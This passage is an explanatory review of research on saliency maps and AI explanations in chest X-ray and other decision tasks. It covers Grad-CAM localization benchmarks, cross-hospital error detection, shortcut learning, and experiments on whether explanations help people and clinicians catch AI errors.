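*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines around ten kinds of finding, and three others marked the same X-rays to measure how well radiologists agree. The simplest score was the hit rate, the share of findings for which the brightest point of a map, or the single point a radiologist chose, lay inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best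 of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and 65.9% lower for lung lesions.

Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and on those with long or irregular shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid described earlier is the cause. If software stretches a 14 by 14 map over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across, which could contain a small nodule and much of the healthy lung around it.

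A badly placed map does not show whether the model or the map is at fault. The model may rely on irrelevant evidence and the map may show this correctly, as a user would want. The model may instead rely on the right evidence while the map misrepresents it, which could lead a reviewer to reject a sound answer. Or both may be wrong. Saporta and colleagues point out that a localization benchmark can't separate these cases. Their results include a puzzling example of this kind. The network was excellent at detecting tubes, wires and other support devices, yet the brightest point of its map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

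The benchmark also doesn't cover most errors, because the main comparison used only findings that were present and that the model had detected. In a wider analysis that included mistakes, maps overlapped better with the reference outlines when the model was more confident, with a modest rank correlation of 0.285. Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use when the model is confident in a positive finding. Some of that correlation may arise only because confident findings are more often real, and a finding that isn't there has no outline for the map to match.

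### Error detection at a new hospital

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can be used to distinguish a model's wrong answers from its right ones. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested both models on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding counted as one decision, giving 303,768 decisions per model.

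The models flagged a finding when its score passed a threshold that the researchers had tuned on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were plenty of errors to detect. The mix of errors also changed with the hospital. The convolutional network caught 42% of cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, though it still ranked the Stanford X-rays well. Warnings on individual cases would be most valuable after a model moves to a new hospital and its errors change like this.

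Grad-CAM maps were again less accurate than radiologists at locating findings. On 520 findings from Stanford, the peak of the map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, while the radiologists' marks did so for 88.8%. The maps' accuracy varied widely by finding. With the convolutional network, the rate was 96% for enlarged hearts at the NIH and 5% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi.

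A hit rate is no use as a warning in practice, because nobody can calculate it without knowing where the disease is. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used a measure that needs no diagnosis, which they call anatomical enrichment. Software outlines the lungs and heart and adds a margin to get a chest region $R$ within the whole image $\Omega$. If $L(u)$ is the map's value at pixel $u$, the enrichment is:

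$$E=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}L(u)\,\Big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega}L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

$E$ is the share of the map's total that falls in the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest takes up. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total, $E$ is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image gives 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame their X-rays differently.

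If maps tend to be more sensible when the model's answer is correct, right flags should have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure gives 0.5. They ran the same test on the model's confidence, defined as the distance between its score and the threshold.

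| | Convolutional network: enrichment | Convolutional network: confidence | Transformer: enrichment | Transformer: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Enrichment was close to useless for telling right flags from wrong ones, except with the convolutional network in Hanoi, where it was still worse than the network's confidence. For that network, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong flags. Most wrong flags came with maps concentrated on the chest, as a doctor would expect for a right flag.

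Adding enrichment to a warning score that already used confidence brought little or no improvement. Chapagai and colleagues used half of the NIH test patients to fit a score based on the model's confidence and how well its answers agreed for an X-ray and its mirror image. They then fitted a second version that also used enrichment. This changed the AUROC for flags by between −0.023 and +0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

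The largest loss was in Hanoi, where the convolutional network's AUROC fell from 0.669 to 0.646. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so concentration was fitted as a sign of error. In Hanoi it was a sign that the flag was correct. Refitting the score with Hanoi's own labelled cases corrected this but brought no clear improvement.

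A change in the mix of findings can produce such a reversal. For example, a model might raise 100 flags for an enlarged heart, all with high enrichment, and 100 for thickened lung lining, all with low enrichment. If 30% of the heart flags and 60% of the lining flags are right at one hospital, flags with high enrichment are right less often there. If the figures at another hospital are 70% and 40%, they are right more often. Enrichment would not help a reader at either hospital decide whether a particular heart flag was right. Chapagai and colleagues think something like this explains much of their result, because the convolutional network's median AUROC within single findings was only 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

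Maps did carry information about findings that the convolutional network had missed. Its map for a disease tended to be more concentrated on the chest when it had missed the disease than when the disease was absent. Most of the missed findings had scores just under the threshold, so confidence already captured most of this information. After refitting with local labels, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. A hospital would need its own labelled cases for this, and Chapagai and colleagues think it would do better to use them to adjust thresholds. A tool that shows heatmaps only for the findings it reports would also hide the maps for missed findings from the reader.

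Both networks' maps passed the scrambling test. Randomizing just the final layer left almost no correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps (0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer). The maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned, but they still failed to separate correct flags from incorrect ones. If a network has learned a misleading association, its map will show that association and still pass the test.

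This is the strongest evidence available on maps alone, but enrichment measures only colour that falls outside the chest. A map centred on the wrong lung therefore scores as well as one centred on the correct lung, though a radiologist might notice the difference. The NIH labels also came from written reports, and some flags that counted as wrong there were probably right, although radiologists had labelled the X-rays from the other sites. Above all, no radiologist looked at these maps while making a diagnosis. Only an experiment with people can show whether readers would learn more from a map than enrichment measures, ignore it, or take a neat red patch as confirmation.

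### Attention maps

Grad-CAM suits convolutional networks better than transformers, and the transformer's Grad-CAM maps in the cross-hospital study were spread almost evenly over the image. LIME and SHAP were no better than Grad-CAM at separating the transformer's right flags from its wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues did not try methods built for transformers, such as the common attention rollout, which combines the attention scores from all layers into a single map. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues cites work in which attention-based maps matched areas of pneumothorax better than Grad-CAM maps did, and doctors rated them higher. It also cites a warning that attention scores alone can mislead.

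*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested attention rollout and 16 other maps on a model that detects AI-generated photographs in shop reviews. The researchers replaced the region that each map highlighted and measured how much the model's score changed. They counted a map as informative only if replacing its region changed the score more than replacing a region chosen without using the model. Of the 17 maps, 12 beat a random map on photographs with a small AI-made edit, and 8 did on fully generated photographs. Attention rollout came third on both kinds of photograph, and no version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage on either.

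The same maps did no better than random on an earlier version of the detector, which had classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. If a model barely responds to the evidence, there is little for a map to show. The detector is not a vision-language model, but the same may well be true of the chest X-ray systems described earlier that answered largely from the wording of the question. A map of such a system's attention to the image could show bright patches that had little to do with its answer.

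### Auditing a model and checking one case

The best case for saliency maps is their use by developers, who can look at many at once. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues applied explanation methods to image classifiers and to programs that play arcade games. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners. Some of the models used sensible strategies and others used naive ones, but standard accuracy figures did not show the difference. The researchers proposed spectral relevance analysis, a partly automated method that groups the heatmaps of many images so that a person can inspect each group for a strategy that makes no sense.

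DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to expose the shortcuts mentioned earlier, such as side markers and image borders. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a model representative of dozens of published ones, made hundreds of slight variations of it, and used them to classify thousands of X-rays. The models performed worse on new collections of images, and the researchers then tried to identify the shortcuts responsible.

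The cause was how researchers had gathered the training images. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognize datasets instead of disease. If all the positive X-rays come from one source and all the negative ones from another, anything that distinguishes the sources, including the style of the lettering, also predicts the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues add that good results on outside data do not rule out such shortcuts, so the explanations could reveal faults that an accuracy test would miss.

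Other teams have used Grad-CAM to find similar faults in their models. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* reports that its COVID-19 model relied heavily on the letter "R", which marks the patient's right side on some X-rays. The paper suggests that hospitals with many COVID-19 patients may have used machines that add the letter automatically, or that staff may have placed it differently for patients lying face down.

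Maps that help little on single cases can still help a developer, who can add up weak evidence over many images. Suppose that a model relying on a side marker produces maps that colour the marker on 30% of X-rays, and that a sound model's maps do so on 20% by accident. One coloured marker is then only weak evidence that the model is faulty. Over 200 X-rays, the faulty model's maps would colour about 60 markers and the sound model's about 40, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The developer needs some idea of the accidental rate, given the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. The developer can also confirm the suspicion as Adebayo and colleagues did, by adding the marker to other images and seeing whether the model's answers change.

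A reviewer with one patient cannot accumulate this evidence, and the model may be right for the wrong reason. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* illustrates this with maps from correct COVID-19 diagnoses, which highlighted relevant areas of the lower lungs. The more detailed maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, Janizek himself recommended explanation methods as a way to "rigorously audit medical AI systems".

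Heatmap audits can also miss diffuse cues, such as the traces of a file format. The first detector that Kuturin and colleagues built scored 0.9999 out of 1, largely because its real and AI-generated photographs came in different file formats. They exposed the fault by converting the generated images to the same format as the real ones, which lowered the score to 0.7254.

An audit can still help the reviewer indirectly. Once developers establish that a model relies on the portable-machine marker, a hospital can correct the model or tell its doctors about the problem. A doctor who knows about it can look for the marker on the X-ray without needing a heatmap.

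## Experiments on accepting right and wrong AI answers

Tests without reviewers can show whether an explanation contains a clue to an error, but not whether people will use it. Much of the experimental evidence on whether people use such clues comes from tasks outside medicine, such as judging product reviews, because researchers can recruit hundreds of people for them at low cost. In these experiments, explanations usually did little to improve accuracy, and in several they also made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

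### Why gains in accuracy were hard to interpret

By 2021, several research groups had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate on its own than people were, with or without its help. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

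When an AI is that much better than its users, they can improve just by copying it more often. Suppose a person copies the AI on a random share $p$ of cases and decides the rest alone. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy and $h$ is the person's, their overall accuracy is:

$$pa+(1-p)h$$

For the hotel reviews, copying half of the AI's answers would give about 69% accuracy, and copying 70% would give about 76%. An explanation that only persuaded people to copy that much more would therefore seem to improve their decisions by seven points. If the AI and the person are equally accurate, the share copied, $p$, makes no difference, and people can gain only by choosing better when to follow the AI.

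### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI had similar accuracy. In two of their three tasks, participants read 50 reviews, of either beers or books, and decided whether each was mostly positive or mostly negative. The third task used 20 logical-reasoning questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

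The researchers recruited 1,626 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and compared groups of about 100. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For most of the groups that worked on reviews, software highlighted the words that LIME rated most influential, the text equivalent of a saliency map. The researchers found no software that could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so they wrote short arguments themselves. Some explanations covered only the AI's chosen answer, while others also made a case for its second choice.

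Participants learned after every item whether they had been right and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. In the review tasks, they earned more for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

The table shows approximate average scores. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) collected the human scores for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

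| | People alone | AI alone | People shown the answer and confidence | People also shown an explanation of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 84% | 90.5% | 92% |
| LSAT questions | 58% | 65% | 69.5% | 68.5% |

In every task, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. Explanations made no significant difference beyond the confidence score, and the average with each type of explanation was within about 1.5 points of the average with the confidence score only. On the LSAT, people working alone did worse than the pilot study had suggested, so the AI was somewhat better than its users on that task.

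Despite these similar totals, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was right than people who saw only the confidence score. When the AI was wrong, they were less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions. Each beer review had only two possible answers, so the lower accuracy there means that they accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on eight. If a participant accepts one more right answer and one more wrong answer, their score stays the same, but they accept about 2 percentage points more of the right answers and 12.5 points more of the wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues tested the totals for statistical significance and described the split between right and wrong answers as a pattern, so the direction of this change is more certain than its size.

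The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Most people working alone found these reviews easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% in the beer task and 11% in the LSAT task.

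For some of the review groups, a researcher rather than LIME chose the phrases to highlight. In the beer task, 53% of people found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the equivalent LIME explanations, but the people who saw them were not significantly more accurate. In their comments, 42% of participants who had seen explanations said they used them, but only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlights to read faster, which could make it easier to miss evidence elsewhere in the text.

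The confidence score also left little for an explanation to add. In both sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 answers it was least confident about, so the error rate was 28% for low-confidence answers and 4% for high-confidence ones. Chapagai and colleagues found something similar with chest X-rays, where the model's confidence was a better warning of error than the heatmap's position. An explanation would be most useful for catching the one high-confidence error in each set, but people had little reason to look for that error.

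### Results pooled across many experiments

Meta-analysis combines the results of separate experiments. To compare results across different tasks, researchers often use the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If individual scores typically vary by about 10 percentage points, as they did in many of these experiments, a standardized difference of 0.1 is about one percentage point of accuracy.

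Schemmer and colleagues found nine suitable articles. People given an AI's answers and explanations scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but that figure includes the benefit of the answers. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the researchers compared people who saw both with people who saw only the answers. Across 11 comparisons, explanations improved accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that interval would run from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.

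The second comparison was small and somewhat mixed. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, so two of the 11 comparisons tested confidence scores instead of reasons. For the same reason, they treated everyone who received AI help in Bansal and colleagues' experiments as having seen an explanation, so those experiments, the largest on the question, contributed nothing to the estimate of what explanations add.

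Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the analysis with 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, the difference between explained and unexplained answers was 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. Explanations seem to have a small average benefit, about one percentage point when scores have a spread of 10 points.

Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear randomization or selective reporting. The difference was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, which was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that scored the input features, those that showed similar examples, and those that described what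 would have changed the AI's answer.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked more broadly whether people and an AI together do better than whichever of them does better alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that the combination did worse by 0.23 on average. The gap was 0.25 when people saw explanations and 0.21 when they didn't, a difference that was not significant. This comparison is less direct than Haag's because it is between different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks, models and participants.

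The relative skill of the people and the AI made a much larger difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, an expert radiologist might handle a wrong AI answer better than these averages imply.

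In two-thirds of Vaccaro and colleagues' results, the AI alone did better than people alone. Much of the pooled evidence therefore has the weakness that Bansal and colleagues identified, and people could improve just by being more willing to copy the AI. In the earlier invented example of 100 outputs, being more willing to accept outputs explained about 2.8 points of the gain, more than the average benefit Haag found. None of the three meta-analyses pooled acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, so they can't show whether explanations helped people catch errors.

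Some individual experiments do provide this information, but their results differ. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people chose insulin doses for a person with diabetes. Those who saw explanations followed the AI more often, whether or not it was right. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged the fat content of meals from photographs. Explanations based on similar examples helped them identify the AI's mistakes, although they preferred and trusted rule-based explanations.

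In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people predicted incomes or repeat offending. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others saw both the answer and a rule explaining it. According to Schemmer and colleagues, participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and explanations did not change this. Explanations therefore often, but not always, increase acceptance of wrong answers.

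### Written reasons from language models

Most of the explanations in these meta-analyses were highlighted words, feature scores, rules or examples. Language models can now write a fluent paragraph for any answer, and people may find that more convincing than a list of scores. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such paragraphs with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether school students would pass a course, and half predicted whether adults earned more than a certain income. Each person made 20 decisions after six for practice, and learned the right answer after each one.

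OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the predictions, which were right about 67% to 76% of the time. All participants saw the prediction, and three-quarters also saw reasons for it, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the model to give its prediction before explaining it. Because a language model writes its text in order, the written reasons could not have produced the prediction.

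Written reasons did not significantly change accuracy, but people who saw neutral reasons followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. Mildly persuasive reasons had a similar but less certain effect, and the increase tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. Marusich and colleagues had expected people to follow the AI more as the reasons became more persuasive, but neutral reasons were enough to produce the increase. Participants may have found the exaggerated reasons less believable.

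Marusich and colleagues then separated the right predictions from the wrong ones. Without reasons, people followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. With reasons, they followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions. People thus became more willing to accept the AI's output and may have become worse at discriminating between right and wrong predictions. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than their finding that people followed the AI more often overall.

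GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026. Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts on newer models and compared the predictions and the wording. Based on this comparison, they did not expect people to respond very differently, but they did not test this with participants.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for improving fairness in health. The proposals had been submitted to MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose, and the evaluators decided which should go on to the next round. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some saw the recommendation along with written reasons for it. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions in total.

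Evaluators who had AI help were 19% more likely to make the decision that the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejecting a proposal. Adding written reasons made them even more likely to follow the recommendation. Evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than without AI, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons, but adding reasons did not improve the decisions further. Lane and colleagues also report some evidence that the reasons led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

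In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the work, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report separate results for objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts, and subjective ones, which called for opinion. Written reasons made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the AI on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often when they saw reasons. This fits Fok and Weld's account of verifiability, since people can check a factual reason against the proposal but have no simple way to check an opinion. Much of what a radiologist decides about a faint shadow is closer to a subjective judgment.

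The earlier version also includes data on mouse movements. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more while examining the recommendation were more likely to override it, especially if they had seen written reasons. Reading the reasons closely may have helped them find faults. However, the researchers did not control how much people clicked, and evaluators who already doubted the recommendation may have looked at it longer.

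Quality is hard to define in this setting because no one knows which proposals would have succeeded. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the technology company Okoone, describes a comparison of the evaluators' decisions with those of four experts. According to the summary, recommendations without reasons brought the evaluators closer to the experts, but adding reasons removed this improvement because evaluators rejected more proposals that the experts would have kept. Lane and colleagues gave a better result for written reasons in 2025, with both kinds of AI help beating work without AI. In both accounts, written reasons brought no gain over a recommendation alone.

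### Wrong reasons and suspicious reasons

A wrong explanation can also do harm when the AI's answer is right. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer et al., 2024) reports an experiment with 160 participants in which some correct advice came with wrong explanations. People learned faulty reasoning from these explanations and performed worse when they later did the task without the AI. The researchers call this a misinformation effect.

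Neither acceptance rate would reveal this harm, because accepting a right answer for a wrong reason counts as a success and the damage appears only in later cases. For example, a trainee doctor who sees a correct diagnosis of pneumonia with a heatmap over a harmless part of the lung could learn to look for disease in the wrong place. A senior radiologist would be more likely to know enough to reject that lesson.

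Other explanations make people suspicious of the AI. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer et al., 2024), people identified occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. Highlighting gendered words changed how often they overrode the AI, but did not make them better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

The suspicion was reasonable, because a person's gender is poor evidence of their occupation. But a model that uses gender can still be right about a particular person, just as the brain-scan model that relied on the eyeball could be right about a particular scan.

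### Crowd workers, low stakes and small samples

Most participants in these experiments were not experts, and the stakes were low. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, participants earned five cents for each correct answer and spent about 17 seconds on each review. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to experts making serious decisions, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Lane and colleagues classed 72 of their evaluators as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. Written reasons had much the same effect on these experts as on the other 156 evaluators. But choosing promising proposals is very different from reading an X-ray, where training gives a radiologist a more reliable way to judge the answer independently.

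Bansal and colleagues, like Marusich and colleagues, also gave their online participants feedback after every decision, so people could quickly learn that the AI made mistakes. Doctors usually don't have this advantage. A radiologist may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never. Bansal and colleagues suspect that feedback is why people resisted the AI's errors on the book reviews. If so, explanations might do more harm without it.

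The AI's error rate was high in these experiments, and each participant used the AI for a single short session. It was wrong on 16% of the reviews, 35% of the LSAT questions and roughly a quarter to a third of the items in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. A medical tool may be wrong much less often on the cases its users see. As described earlier, the same change in acceptance looks more beneficial when the AI is right more often, so with such a tool a rise in overall accuracy could more easily hide missed errors.

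An experiment can also find no significant difference because it was too small. Marusich and colleagues tested each style of explanation on 80 participants, who made 20 decisions each. With scores around 70%, chance alone would make individual scores vary by about 10 points. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of roughly 4.5 points between two groups, but it could easily have missed a gain of 2 points. The field experiment may also have been too small. It had 228 participants in the end, while what appears to be its entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists a planned size of around 400.

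Haag's much larger sample makes a big average gain in accuracy unlikely, but the effect may vary with the kind of explanation and task. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect of explanations in another experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would range from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 7.

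## Clinicians reading with heatmaps and marked regions

Clinicians should be better able than online volunteers to use an explanation. They know the disease, have the patient's history and can examine the image themselves, so a heatmap that means little to a layperson might help them see that an answer is wrong. Several research groups have tested this with heatmaps, and others have used arrows, boxes and outlines that mark a finding.

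### Models built to make prior-driven errors

The University of Michigan experiment introduced at the start is the closest test of prior-driven errors. Jabbour and colleagues published it in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states online about nine patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians read each patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results and looked at a chest X-ray. They then assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD separately, because some patients had several of these conditions and some had none.

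The survey began with two patients and no AI, as a baseline. The next six came with an AI score from 0 to 100 for each disease. Standard models supplied all the scores for three of these patients, and a biased model supplied one score for each of the other three. The last patient came with advice from an imaginary colleague who was always right, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone. The Grad-CAM heatmaps appeared only for scores above 50.

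Syfrah lists three biases, and each clinician encountered one of them. One was the link between obesity and heart failure from the opening example. The pneumonia model gave a high score to every patient aged 80 or over, and the COPD model gave a high score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. A clinician might share the biases about obesity and age, but the filter was unrelated to the patient.

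The age-biased model had learned to predict age, but the researchers presented its output to clinicians as a pneumonia score. In an example map published by the University of Michigan, the brightest colours lie on the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bones lose density with age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. A map from the standard model, for a patient who did have pneumonia, covers part of one lung.

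Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team had meant the faults to be obvious, with the biased models focusing entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. The age map fits that description well. The filter fits it less clearly because it is a diffuse cue, though a clinician could still have suspected from colour outside the lungs that something was wrong with the COPD score.

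Without AI, 73.0% of clinicians' judgments were correct. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Scores alone | Scores and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased scores lowered diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard scores raised it. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Live Science reports that clinicians also chose the correct treatment less often with the biased AI (55.1% of the time, whether or not they saw heatmaps) than without AI (70.3%).

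### How much the heatmaps could have helped

With biased AI, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Heatmaps could therefore have lowered accuracy by nearly three more points or recovered almost two-thirds of the 11.3 points lost with biased AI. The experiment does rule out a full recovery, because clinicians who saw heatmaps remained at least 4.9 points below their own baseline.

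The accuracy measure may also understate the effect. The trial record defines accuracy over all three diagnoses, but only one diagnosis had biased scores. If the published figures follow that definition and the whole loss fell on the biased diagnosis, accuracy on that diagnosis dropped by about 34 points. The 2.3-point difference would then correspond to about 7 points on that diagnosis, with an interval from roughly −8 to 22.

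The 2.3-point difference may overstate how much the heatmaps helped clinicians catch the bias, because clinicians also saw heatmaps with the sound scores for the other two diseases. When all the scores came from standard models, the group with heatmaps gained 1.5 points more than the group without. If heatmaps helped just as much with the two sound scores when the third was biased, that help would account for about one of the 2.3 points, leaving little more than one point for catching the bias.

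The results give no better support to the opposite fear, that heatmaps make wrong answers more convincing. If the maps had only made clinicians more willing to accept a high score, accuracy with the biased models should have fallen further. Estimated accuracy was instead slightly higher with the maps, although the interval also includes some harm. The accuracy figures don't show how often clinicians accepted right and wrong scores, so we can't tell from them whether the maps changed clinicians' ability to distinguish the two or their general readiness to accept scores.

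### Whether clinicians understood the maps

To benefit from the age map, a clinician must notice that the colour lies on the bones, recognise that pneumonia would not show there, and conclude that the score rests on irrelevant evidence. They must then set the score aside and diagnose the patient from the other evidence. The diagnosis can go wrong at any of these steps, and accuracy alone does not show which one failed.

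Clinicians probably found it harder to infer from an odd heatmap that the model's score was unreliable than to see that the map highlighted the wrong anatomy, since any hospital doctor can tell a collarbone from a lung. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. Someone unaware of this might mistake colour on the bones for a display quirk. Jabbour and colleagues suggested that clinicians may need more training with explanations, and that text might describe a model's behaviour better than an image.

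Training may not be enough to help reviewers catch AI errors. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people who had been told about shortcuts and then saw heatmaps still gave faulty classifiers a middling rating. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors who use AI, cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

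The participants also were not radiologists, who usually read X-rays, though they were the kind of clinicians who decide on treatment in hospitals. They worked through an online survey, where mistakes harmed nobody. Busy clinicians have less time to question why a heatmap colors the bones yellow. In an editorial published with the trial, Khera and colleagues warned that time pressure would probably make such errors worse, according to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope.

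An AI can withhold doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians worked alone, with every AI prediction, or with an AI that withheld some predictions likely to do harm. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased the number of missed cases. The researchers chose what to withhold using the patients' true diagnoses, with some deliberate noise. A hospital would have to choose without knowing the diagnosis, so the benefit in practice would depend on how well it could predict the model's errors.

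### Heatmaps on retinal photographs

Sayres and colleagues (2019) tested heatmaps with ophthalmologists reading retinal images in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Ten ophthalmologists graded its severity on a five-level scale, from none to the most advanced form. They graded images without the model, with its predicted grades, or with both its grades and a heatmap. The heatmaps used integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

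The predicted grades improved the doctors' accuracy. Grades and heatmaps together improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy but reduced it for patients without. A healthy eye has the lowest grade, so any grading error is an over-diagnosis. The heatmap could lead doctors to over-diagnose by drawing their attention to a harmless spot.

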